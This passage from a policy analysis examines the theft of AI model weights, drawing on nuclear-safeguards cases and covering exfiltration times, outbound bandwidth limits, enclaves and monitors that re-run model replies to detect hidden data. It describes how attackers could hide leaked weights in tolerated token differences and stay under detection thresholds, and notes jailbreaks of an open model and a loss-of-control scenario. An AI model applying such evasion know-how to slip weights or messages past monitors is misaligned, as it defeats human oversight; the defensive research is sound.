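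The IAEA claims less for inspections than its critics sometimes suggest. Cochran himself notes that its advisers proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The IAEA's glossary lists deterrence as a separate objective and describes it as something that can't really be quantified. A state may decide against diverting material if it expects the IAEA to find out within weeks, even if it would have a bomb by then. This is the same reasoning as the view that late punishment prevents the next theft, and it has the same weakness, because deterrence requires somebody to impose the punishment.

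The IAEA's assumptions also allow some extra time that the table doesn't show. Hardly any state has a tested bomb design ready for its plutonium. Cochran uses the Hiroshima bomb to show that the conversion times are realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. But Los Alamos had spent more than two years preparing, and such preparations can reveal a state's plans. One untested bomb may not protect a state from sanctions or attack, so the political benefit may come much later than the technical capability.

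AI models leave less of this slack. A country with its own leading AI companies has already lawfully bought chips and trained engineers to run large models. Similar preparations might expose a bomb programme, but here they would look like ordinary business.

### North Korea, 2002 to 2006

The North Korean case shows the difference between detecting a violation quickly and responding to it quickly. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its nuclear site at Yongbyon, where about 8,000 spent fuel rods had been stored under watch since the mid-1990s, and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

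The detection time D was practically zero, because North Korea had announced what it was doing. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council imposed no penalty. By its own account, North Korea finished reprocessing the rods in mid-2003, which would have given it roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, more than three significant quantities. Six countries began negotiations in August. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, 45 months after it expelled the inspectors, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

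Forty-five months was long enough for almost any response, but China and Russia opposed sanctions, the United States was going to war in Iraq, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. A critic of arms control would say that governments usually find reasons like these not to act, and that a victim of weight theft would too.

But the best opportunity to undo the violation had passed long before the test. While the rods were in a storage pond at Yongbyon, outsiders knew where the plutonium was. Once North Korea had extracted it, 30 kilograms of the metal would have filled less than two litres. Satellites could not have found that, and inspectors searching the country would have had as little hope of finding it as of finding a disk of stolen weights.

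Unlike model weights, plutonium is limited in supply. North Korea could make a handful of bombs from those rods, and each test used some of the metal. To get more, it had to run its reactor again, which gives off heat and steam that satellites can see. Outsiders could therefore roughly estimate the arsenal's maximum size without finding it. A thief can copy a stolen model without using it up, and only the number of chips limits how many copies can run.

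### Iran in late 2026

Iran reversed much of its nuclear program under the 2015 nuclear agreement but kept the ability to rebuild it. It shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and accepted an enrichment limit of 3.67 percent. Inspectors verified these steps. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, and in 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent. Its engineers still knew how to do the work the agreement had restricted, and they resumed it with better centrifuges.

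On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The strikes damaged the facilities but also ended most of the monitoring. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A deal on the inspectors' return, signed in Cairo in September 2025, lasted until November. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published this chronology in a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report.

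According to that report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the 2025 strikes. It has not been able to verify any of that uranium since. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but could not enter any other facility, and that the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Further attacks followed in the war that began in February 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after finding the breach.

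The missing uranium contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Under the 2001 goals, inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. Nobody can say where one of the enrichment plants is, either. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing began before the visit, and no inspector has ever been inside.

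None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran denies wanting one. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the facilities the strikes had damaged, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). In November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Washington had met Iran's conditions.

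If inspectors do get in, they can weigh the uranium. If they found all 440 kilograms, they would know, within the error of their instruments, that Iran had put none of it into a bomb. Investigators who found a stolen model on a disk could not tell from that whether anyone had copied or used it.

### Stolen designs and finished bombs

In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs from the Dutch firm where he worked. Dutch officials suspected him early but let him leave, and Pakistan had enriched uranium for weapons within about a decade. Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran, whose first centrifuges were based on it. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 and let the United States fly out the equipment and a set of bomb drawings. Investigators afterwards found electronic plans for a more advanced bomb on computers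 belonging to Swiss members of the network. The United States had moved the centrifuges to a warehouse in Tennessee, but nobody could say how many copies of the files remained.

That is very close to the pessimists' description of stolen weights. The main difference is that a model's weights are the finished product, while a drawing only shows how to build something. Pakistan still had to find special steels, build a plant and learn through repeated failure to keep the machines spinning.

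Finished bombs are less obviously comparable to stolen weights, because a state can take them apart. South Africa built six and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors later compared its production records with the uranium it still had and found no sign that it had kept any back. But South Africa disarmed by choice. North Korea wants to keep its bombs, and nobody has tried to take them by force because it can threaten to use them. A stolen model resembles the North Korean bomb if it gives the thief a comparable threat, such as the power to disable hospitals or electricity grids. A model that only helps a company sell a better chatbot does not protect its holder in this way.

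Model weights differ from weapons mostly in degree. Missiles, radars and enrichment halls are large and slow to replace, so destroying them returns a violator most of the way to where it started. Separated plutonium, however, is almost as easy to hide as a disk, and designs and skills are as easy to copy as any file and survive bombing. Weights combine the worst of these properties because they are small, copyable and ready to use. The closest thing to a difference in kind is that nobody can account for stolen weights, since copying them leaves no shortfall to measure.

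For half a century, governments have kept inspecting plutonium even though inspectors cannot promise timely warning, and they have also restricted the sale of reprocessing and enrichment plants. A stolen model needs a data centre instead, and the countries most likely to steal a leading model already have many of them.

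## How long it takes to copy a model out, and who can notice

Cutting the connection stops a theft only while the intruder is still copying the weights, so the detection delay D plus the response time R must be shorter than the copying time. The victim can lengthen the copying time in advance by controlling its own network.

### The arithmetic of copying

The copying time is the size of the file in bits divided by the rate at which the intruder can send data out. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and about three months at 1 megabit a second.

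Suppose an alarm sounds five minutes after copying starts, and the security team takes another ten minutes to cut the connection. At 10 gigabits a second, the thief finishes copying the file nearly two minutes before the cut, but at 100 megabits a second, has only about 1 percent of it by then.

Slow copying also gives the victim more chances to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the same chance p of detecting the intruder each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The table uses an invented p of 5 percent.

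| Usable outbound rate | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance of finishing undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Over 99.9 percent |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 95 percent |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | Under 1 percent |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic because Brown and colleagues hold p constant for simplicity. An intruder who has stayed hidden for two months is likely to be better at hiding than most, so the chance of catching them on day 61 is lower than on day one. Even so, a defender with mediocre alarms gains a lot by slowing the copying.

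### Why companies limit outbound traffic

Model weights are much larger than the text customers receive. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service generates ten pages of 500 words a day. That is about 30 kilobytes, so a terabyte would hold a day's text for about 33 million users. A company can limit the traffic leaving the servers that hold its weights to roughly what its customers need, and a thief copying the weights over the network has to stay within that limit.

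When Anthropic tightened its security under AI Safety Level 3 in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. It expected to lower the limits until an intruder would find it very difficult to get a model out before being caught. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was blocking outbound connections that nobody had explicitly approved. Both accounts are more than a year old and neither includes a rate, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft from either company would take.

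The company has to set a looser limit for products that send more data. Half an hour of speech at telephone quality is about 14 megabytes, nearly 500 times as much as the ten pages of text, and video takes far more. Heavy traffic can make even a text service a risk. If the service sends out a terabyte a day, an average of 93 megabits a second, an intruder who could use all of that traffic could copy a one-terabyte model in a day.

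Network limits don't stop an employee from copying the model onto a portable drive. At 500 megabytes a second, copying the whole model to a fast drive takes 33 minutes. Brown and colleagues don't cover this case, which companies have to deal with through guards, locked rooms and restrictions on who can read the file.

### Checking the replies

If other ways out are blocked, an intruder who controls a server may try to hide pieces of the weights in the server's replies to customers. The company cannot block those replies without closing its business. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect such hidden data.

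A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking at random among several likely ones. The computer generates this randomness from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who runs the same model on the same question with the same seed should get almost the same reply. If an intruder changes tokens to carry hidden data, the reply will differ from the one the model should have given.

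In the proposed system, the company logs every question, reply and seed. A separate server with a trusted copy of the model re-runs a random sample of them and compares the tokens, and the security team investigates large differences. This server has the finished reply, so it can check every token in one pass, which takes much less computing than writing the reply did.

A small random sample of replies can be enough to detect stolen data. At 2 kilobytes each, a terabyte of replies is 500 million. If 1 percent of them carry stolen data, checking 100,000 at random, or one in 5,000, would turn up about 1,000 that do.

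But honest replies also differ slightly, because chips round numbers differently depending on how they group the work. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. In the experiments, this left about 2 percent of tokens undetermined. The checker has to tolerate some of these differences, and an intruder can hide data among them.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information an intruder could hide in the differences that the checker accepts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, they put it below 0.5 percent of what the replies could otherwise carry. That slows the theft more than 200-fold, so copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They expect real leaks to be slower still, because the calculation gives an upper limit on the hidden information. They tested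 four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions, so the figure could differ for a much larger commercial model.

### What the check has to trust

The 200-fold slowdown holds even if the intruder controls the server that writes the replies, but it assumes that the intruder does not control the server that checks them and cannot alter the log or predict which replies the company will sample. It also assumes that every outgoing reply matches an incoming question, and that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as stolen laptops, stolen backups or signals hidden in the timing of messages.

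A government's hackers who have reached the model's servers may well reach the log too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server almost entirely disconnected from other networks, which is possible because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly. They also say that their system cannot protect weights by itself, and that it detects hidden messages but doesn't prevent them. A company could still use it to hold back a suspicious reply and generate a new one.

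Rinberg and colleagues aim to help companies move from level three to level four on RAND's security scale, where a company could withstand most standard operations by the leading hacking states. They thank a colleague for insights from implementing the system in real-world settings but do not say where.

### False alarms

Rinberg and colleagues give two figures for how often the check wrongly flags an honest token. The rate is below 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the list of contributions. If errors are independent, a 500-token reply has about a 99 percent chance of containing a false alarm at a rate of 1 percent, and about a 5 percent chance at 0.01 percent. Either rate would produce far too many false alarms for a security team to investigate every flagged token, so the team has to combine evidence from many replies. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to each company to decide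 how.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried the 2025 rule with an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, a policy the earlier paper had not prescribed. The alarm went off in nearly every series of 250 honest replies and completely missed the simpler of their two simulated attackers. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.

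Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at one and sounds an alarm if the score reaches 200. The score rises when replies differ from the re-run in ways that honest replies rarely do, and otherwise falls or stays the same. If the traffic is honest, the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. They allow another half a percent for errors in measuring honest traffic, so the total risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. The guarantee holds only while the traffic resembles the 250 replies used to set up the monitor for each model, so the company may have to repeat the set-up when its customers' questions or its software change.

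The monitor caught the simpler attacker in every simulated series, typically after 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knew the seeds kept some slow leaks undetected for all 250 replies, and on two of the four models the monitor caught almost none of that attacker's leaks. These leaks carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day produces roughly 250 billion tokens, so leaking a one-terabyte file at 0.03 bits per token would take almost three years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that such a leak could still carry a small secret, such as a password.

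These copying times are all for the full-size file, but Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing it could cut the time from months to days. Limits on outbound traffic and checks on replies therefore give a company less time than these figures suggest, and it should plan to respond within hours.

### Weights that run only on approved machines

A company can also try to make a stolen file useless by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to machines it has approved. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this works on NVIDIA chips. A server must first present a cryptographic certificate showing that its hardware and software have not been tampered with. A separate service then releases the key, and the server decrypts the model inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware that even the administrator cannot look into.

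A thief who copied the encrypted file would have a terabyte of unreadable data, because the key service would not release the key to the thief's machines. The pessimists' argument about irreversibility would no longer matter, because the thief could never run the copied model. The time to benefit B would be infinite, so the condition D + R < B would hold for any detection delay.

Companies have some way to go before they can rely on this. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Respondents ranked protecting weights and other components with secure enclaves fourth, and designing and building a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth, both as work still to be done. They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging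 AI first, which suggests that they would not want to depend on hardware alone even if both projects succeeded.

AI companies have so far shown more public interest in using enclaves to protect their customers' questions. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had published papers about it. Customers can check the hardware's certificate to see exactly which program will read their question. Miller also describes a recent test in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in questions to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. A company that routes customers' questions to many providers then dropped three of the providers, one of which apparently runs all its models in enclaves. Three providers are too few to show much, but an enclave evidently doesn't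 guarantee that questions stay private.

A break-in on 8 November at NEAR AI, a company that runs open models in enclaves, shows why. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder used a flaw in SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, to execute code on one of the company's servers. The enclave was designed to keep out the server's operator and the machine around it, but the vulnerable program was running inside the enclave. The intruder could have read customers' questions as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. From that server, the intruder reached other systems, downloaded the account details of about 100 users, and got into 18 AI agents running outside the enclaves.

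NEAR AI's report does not discuss weights, and a thief would gain little by stealing an open model. Applying the case to a secret model is a fairly safe inference. The program that runs a model has to use the decrypted weights, so an intruder who controls that program may be able to read them. The intruder would then have to send them out, and a limit on outbound traffic would slow this down just as it would without an enclave. Companies therefore need both an enclave and a limit on outbound traffic. A hardware module that kept the weights even from the program using them would be a much stronger defence, and that may be the sort of module the experts want built.

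### Noticing an intruder, and knowing what it took

D is hard to measure, as the two Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026 showed. The second, on 24 October, has the more detailed timeline. The Russian magazine *Inc. Russia* (2026) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity the same day, which would make D less than a day. But according to Greig, Notion, a customer that makes office software, heard nothing until 2 November, nine days later.

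At that point the incident seemed to affect only artificial test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have taken real customer records, and on 8 November it became clear which ones. The confirmed list came 15 days after the intrusion was noticed, although Fireworks may have known some of this before it told Notion. UNN, citing Bloomberg, reported that the intruders had accessed tens of thousands of files, and someone had to work out what they contained.

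Other attackers were already using what they had taken. *Inc. Russia* reports that an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor, which makes programming software, had given Fireworks, and used exposed credentials to publish a malicious software extension. Cursor blocked the last of this activity on 1 November, a day before Notion learned of the incident.

The two kinds of knowledge matter for different responses. A company only needs to know that someone is inside to cut the connection, and it should not wait to find out what they want. Warning allies or starting emergency software repairs would make sense only if the government knew, or at least thought it likely, that a particular model had been stolen. For those responses, D runs until the victim knows what was taken. If a laboratory discovered an intrusion within a day but needed another 15 to establish that its weights had been stolen,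 the thief would have more than two weeks to look for software flaws before the repairs began.

A company can shorten the gap by treating the weights as stolen whenever an intruder has reached the servers that hold them. This would cause some false alarms, and if a government warned its allies about every one, they would soon become less attentive. Good records of who read the file and how much data left the network are a better solution. Limits on outbound traffic also help. If the weights take up a terabyte and only 50 gigabytes could have left during the break-in, the company knows that the thief doesn't have the whole file.

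The owner is unlikely to detect the theft from what the thief does afterwards. Greig reports that Google's security researchers have seen criminals run up more than $100,000 of charges in a day on stolen access to AI models. The victim will eventually notice a bill that large, but a thief who runs stolen weights on its own chips creates no charges for the owner to notice.

### Alarms that only the victim can check

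Bandwidth limits, checks on the model's replies and access records are all inside the victim's network, so the victim can use them without the other government's consent. For the same reason, they are poor evidence that a government has broken a no-theft pledge.

An alarm from the reply-checking system means that some replies were not what the model should have produced. Rinberg and colleagues note that ordinary software faults will also set it off, and they count this as an advantage because the system can also find bugs. If a team rules out faults, it knows that an intruder was using the replies to send out data, but not who received the data. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief would collect it through fake customer accounts, whose owners may be hard to trace.

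The victim would find it hard to convince a third country of the theft. That country could repeat the check only if it had the questions, replies, seeds and model, so the victim would have to hand over its customers' conversations and the weights it was trying to protect. If it supplied only a summary, the accused government could say that the victim had invented it. Rinberg and colleagues assume a log that an intruder cannot alter unnoticed, but an outsider would also have to believe that the victim itself had not altered it. Satellite photographs of a missile silo are easier to verify because other countries can take their own.

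Brown and colleagues instead favour forensic watermarks as evidence. These are hidden patterns that an owner places in its weights to identify them as its own, and the paper finds them cheap and reasonably robust. If a copy turned up later, the owner could show where it had come from, perhaps to a court or a neutral expert. But somebody would first have to get hold of the copy, and a state that stole the weights would keep them in its own data centres. The watermark would also not show whether the holder had stolen the weights or bought them from someone who had.

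A victim that stops a theft partway has the least evidence to show. If it cuts the connection after a third of the file has been copied, the thief has no working model for anyone to find and no advantage for anyone to measure, and the accused government can deny that its hackers were ever there. The victim has done what Nitze asked for by denying the violator the benefit of the violation, but it may never persuade another government that there was one.

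## How long a stolen model stays worth having

Cutting the connection is useless once the thief has the complete file. The victim can still reduce what the thief gains, but only during the model's useful life, U. This runs from the end of B, when the thief begins to benefit, until the model no longer gives the thief an advantage.

How long a stolen model stays worth having depends on what the thief wants. A company that sells the services of a stolen model profits from its relative advantage over competitors' models, which fades as better models appear. Someone who wants to break into hospital networks needs only a model good enough to find the flaws in them. This capability is absolute, so better models elsewhere don't reduce it unless somebody uses them to repair the hospitals' software.

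### How often the best model changes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each language model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It counted 17 models that led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

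Seven weeks would be a poor estimate of U, because the second-best model is still worth having. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and the new leader may come from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 until o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 consecutive days in total. A foreign government with a stolen copy of o1-mini would have fallen behind OpenAI in December, but it might still have had a better model than any company in its own country.

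### The alternative of waiting

A thief gains the difference between the stolen model and what it could have had without stealing. That is at least the best open-weight model, since anyone can download one. A government that wants a leading closed model, which customers can use only through its developer's service, can wait until an open model is equally good and get much the same thing free and without risk. The main benefit of stealing the closed model is therefore getting it sooner.

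In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of random resamples of the test results, a definition that favours the open models. If the open model has to have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. A government deciding whether to steal a model should probably use the higher figure, since it wants a model that really is as good.

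Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a simpler count in December with a different index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been out for 64 days when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its score. By 3 December no better open model was available, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until the next strong open release, so the result depends on the date of the count. Other large open models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind when their weights came out.

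Suppose an open model catches up five months after a closed model's release. A thief that copies the closed model on the day of release and needs a month to start benefiting has four months before anyone can download an equivalent. If it copies the model three months later, it has only one. As a formula,

U = open-model lag − age of the model when stolen − B.

A model's age at theft is counted from its public release, so it is negative for a model stolen before then. A thief that takes the same model two months before release gets six months of use from it.

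The limit is rough. Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. The limit assumes, too, that developers keep publishing strong open models. If American companies stop distillation, Chinese open models may fall further behind, and a stolen copy would stay valuable longer.

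Epoch AI has also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is longer than the lag for open models, perhaps partly because those include American models such as Llama. But anyone in China could download Llama too, so the shorter lag is the better limit on how much a Chinese thief would gain. A country whose companies have unpublished models better than their published ones would gain even less.

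### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suitable for a data analyst to ones for people with ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. On one with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.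 The networks also lack active defenders, so the results show little about attacks on well-protected targets.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in building exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American test put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the American leaders at exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. When the best closed models improve this suddenly, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable.

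Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of that gap by September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that it can build complete exploits on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch, found a similar lag by combining benchmarks. Most of these figures suggest that a thief who stole a leading hacking model on its release would have had about half a year before an open-weight model matched it.

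### Harm that outlasts the lead

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues say defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief who copied the model in April could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day, while one who copied it in late August would have gained a few weeks at most before GLM-5.3 was available to everyone.

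GLM-5.3 is also nearly as easy to misuse as a stolen model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Once such a model is public, the earlier theft adds little danger, because any hacker can download a model comparable to the stolen one.

An ageing model stays useful to attackers until developers check their code with something better before releasing it and users update quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The developers had already published the fixes, so anyone could study them to learn what was wrong. Each fix therefore gives attackers a new opening until users install it, and new software brings new flaws as well.

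The damage can also outlast the thief's advantage over other hackers. A hacker who used a flaw to break into a power company in May may have left a hidden way back in, and fixing the flaw in September won't remove it. So U understates the harm from a hacking model, even when it correctly measures how long the advantage lasted.

None of these measurements covers biological weapons, and AISI says its results cannot be extended to other abilities. If developers of open models left out the most dangerous biological knowledge, no free substitute would appear. A stolen model that had that knowledge could remain dangerous for the years it takes to prepare drugs and vaccines.

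### What the file does not include

A thief may have too few chips to use the model fully for all of U, but that would barely hinder hacking. At Anthropic's advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000.

AI research takes far more computing power. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Giving 500 researchers the same amount would take $1.2 million worth a day, enough for about 14,000 of those simulated attacks. Customer prices probably include a profit, so the thief's costs would be lower, but it would still need the chips.

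Engineering knowledge is another limit. A thief without experienced engineers may not be able to rely on the stolen model to write the software needed to run it efficiently on many chips. OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing this kind of code.

The thief also lacks most of what it would need to build the next version, because the weights don't come with the training data, the practice problems, the programs that graded the answers, or the notes on which experiments failed. Without these, the thief can still make small changes to the model, but it needs its own training methods to keep up with the owner's next one. If it stole the training code as well, U would be longer.

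The thief's own developers can still use the stolen model to write as many answers as they like for training their next model, since no owner can close their accounts. The new model would then keep some of the benefit after the stolen one was out of date.

### How much a late response can deny

A response that comes after the thief has begun to benefit does not meet Nitze's standard in full, but it can still take away part of the gain. Suppose the thief gains evenly over the model's useful life and the response ends the gain completely. The benefit starts at B and would stop by itself at B + U. The response takes effect at D + R, so it removes the remaining B + U − D − R months. The share of the benefit it denies is

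(B + U − D − R) / U.

The formula holds when D + R falls between B and B + U. A response before B prevents all use of the stolen model, and one after B + U prevents none of it.

In the example of the model stolen on its release day, B = 1 month and U = 4 months. If the victim takes two months to detect the theft and one month to respond, the share denied is (1 + 4 − 2 − 1) / 4, or half. If detection takes six months, the numerator is −2, meaning the response comes two months after the model has lost its value, and the share denied is zero.

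The even gain is a convenient assumption. A thief searching for software flaws would probably find the easiest ones early, so the last column below assumes that the rate of gain starts high and falls steadily to zero over the four months. The share denied is then the square of the even-gain share.

| Detection delay D | Response takes effect | Share denied, even gain | Share denied, falling gain |
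| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 months | Month 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 1 month | Month 2 | 75 percent | 56 percent |
| 2 months | Month 3 | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 3 months | Month 4 | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| 4 months or more | Month 5 or later | 0 | 0 |

If the thief's gain builds up evenly over the stolen model's useful life, each month of delay reduces the share the victim can deny by a quarter of the total. Faster progress in open models leaves less time to respond. If an equivalent model appeared two months sooner, the useful life, U, would be two months and a response in month 3 would deny nothing, although the theft would also be worth only half as much to the thief.

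Few responses are fully effective. If new chip restrictions only halved the thief's use of the model from month 3 onward, they would deny a quarter of the benefit. Partial denial still makes deterrence easier. In the earlier example, the punishment had to exceed 33 to deter a thief that gained 10 and had a 0.3 chance of being caught. If the thief also lost half the gain when caught, a punishment of about 28 would be enough.

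### A model that helps to build its successor

These calculations assume that the thief's advantage ends when a better model appears. But if the stolen model can do AI research, the thief could use it to build a better one, and use that one to build the next, so the benefit could last after the stolen model was obsolete. Wasil and colleagues list this feedback loop among the assumptions behind their emergency scenarios and call it plausible, not certain. In their loss-of-control scenario, a company's research becomes two to three times faster with one generation of models and ten times faster with the next.

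How much this matters depends on the speed-up. If a stolen model makes the thief's research 1.2 times as fast for four months, the thief does 4.8 months of work in that time and keeps a gain of a little over three weeks. At three times the speed, the thief gains eight months, about equal to the lead China would erase by stealing the best American model. At ten times, the gain is three years.

OpenAI's report gives some idea of the present speed-up. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents, working alone, rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent at launching them. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the work.

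The share of tasks that agents complete does not directly measure how much they speed up research, however. If two-to-four-hour tasks fill a third of a researcher's time and agents complete half of them, the researcher saves a sixth of the working day and gets 1.2 times as much done. Time spent checking which tasks the agents got wrong reduces that gain. The estimate omits the longer and shorter tasks that agents also do, so the true figure may be higher. It also omits the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, which agents can't shorten much.

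The evidence also calls for caution because OpenAI measured its own agents, estimated how long a person would have taken on each task, and has a commercial interest in impressive results. OpenAI itself describes the picture as partial. If research automation were already giving companies a compounding advantage, one of them should by now be pulling steadily ahead, but Epoch's count of leading models shows no long lead up to June 2026. That count excludes any models the companies didn't release.

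OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. By that estimate, a team with the agents and 70 percent of its chips would do as well as one with all its chips and no agents, so having the agents is like having about 1.4 times the computing power. A thief with a quarter of OpenAI's chips and the stolen agents would do about as well as a laboratory with 36 percent of OpenAI's chips and no agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a thief short of chips would remain well behind.

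The victim still has the model after the theft, so if it speeds up both sides equally, the thief can catch up but cannot pull ahead. The thief may still gain a great deal. If the owner would otherwise have worked three times as fast as everyone else, its lead would have grown by eight months every four months, and the theft stops that growth. An American government that had counted on this growing lead would lose much more than the eight-month lead it had at the time of the theft.

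A thief could move ahead of the owner if the owner paused to make its systems safer and the thief did not, as in Wasil and colleagues' stolen-weights scenario. The owner might then feel forced to end the pause early.

The formula for the share of benefit denied is misleading when a theft gives a lasting advantage. U is then very large, and as U grows the share approaches 100 percent for any response within a few months. But the formula assumes that the response ends the whole benefit. By the time of the response, the thief would have a better model of its own and new research methods, and it would keep both even if the response stopped every stolen copy from running.

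At a speed-up near 1.2, U would still be only months, and the thief's lasting gain would be small. But the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so a government that signed a no-theft pledge based on a speed-up near 1.2 could soon find that estimate out of date.
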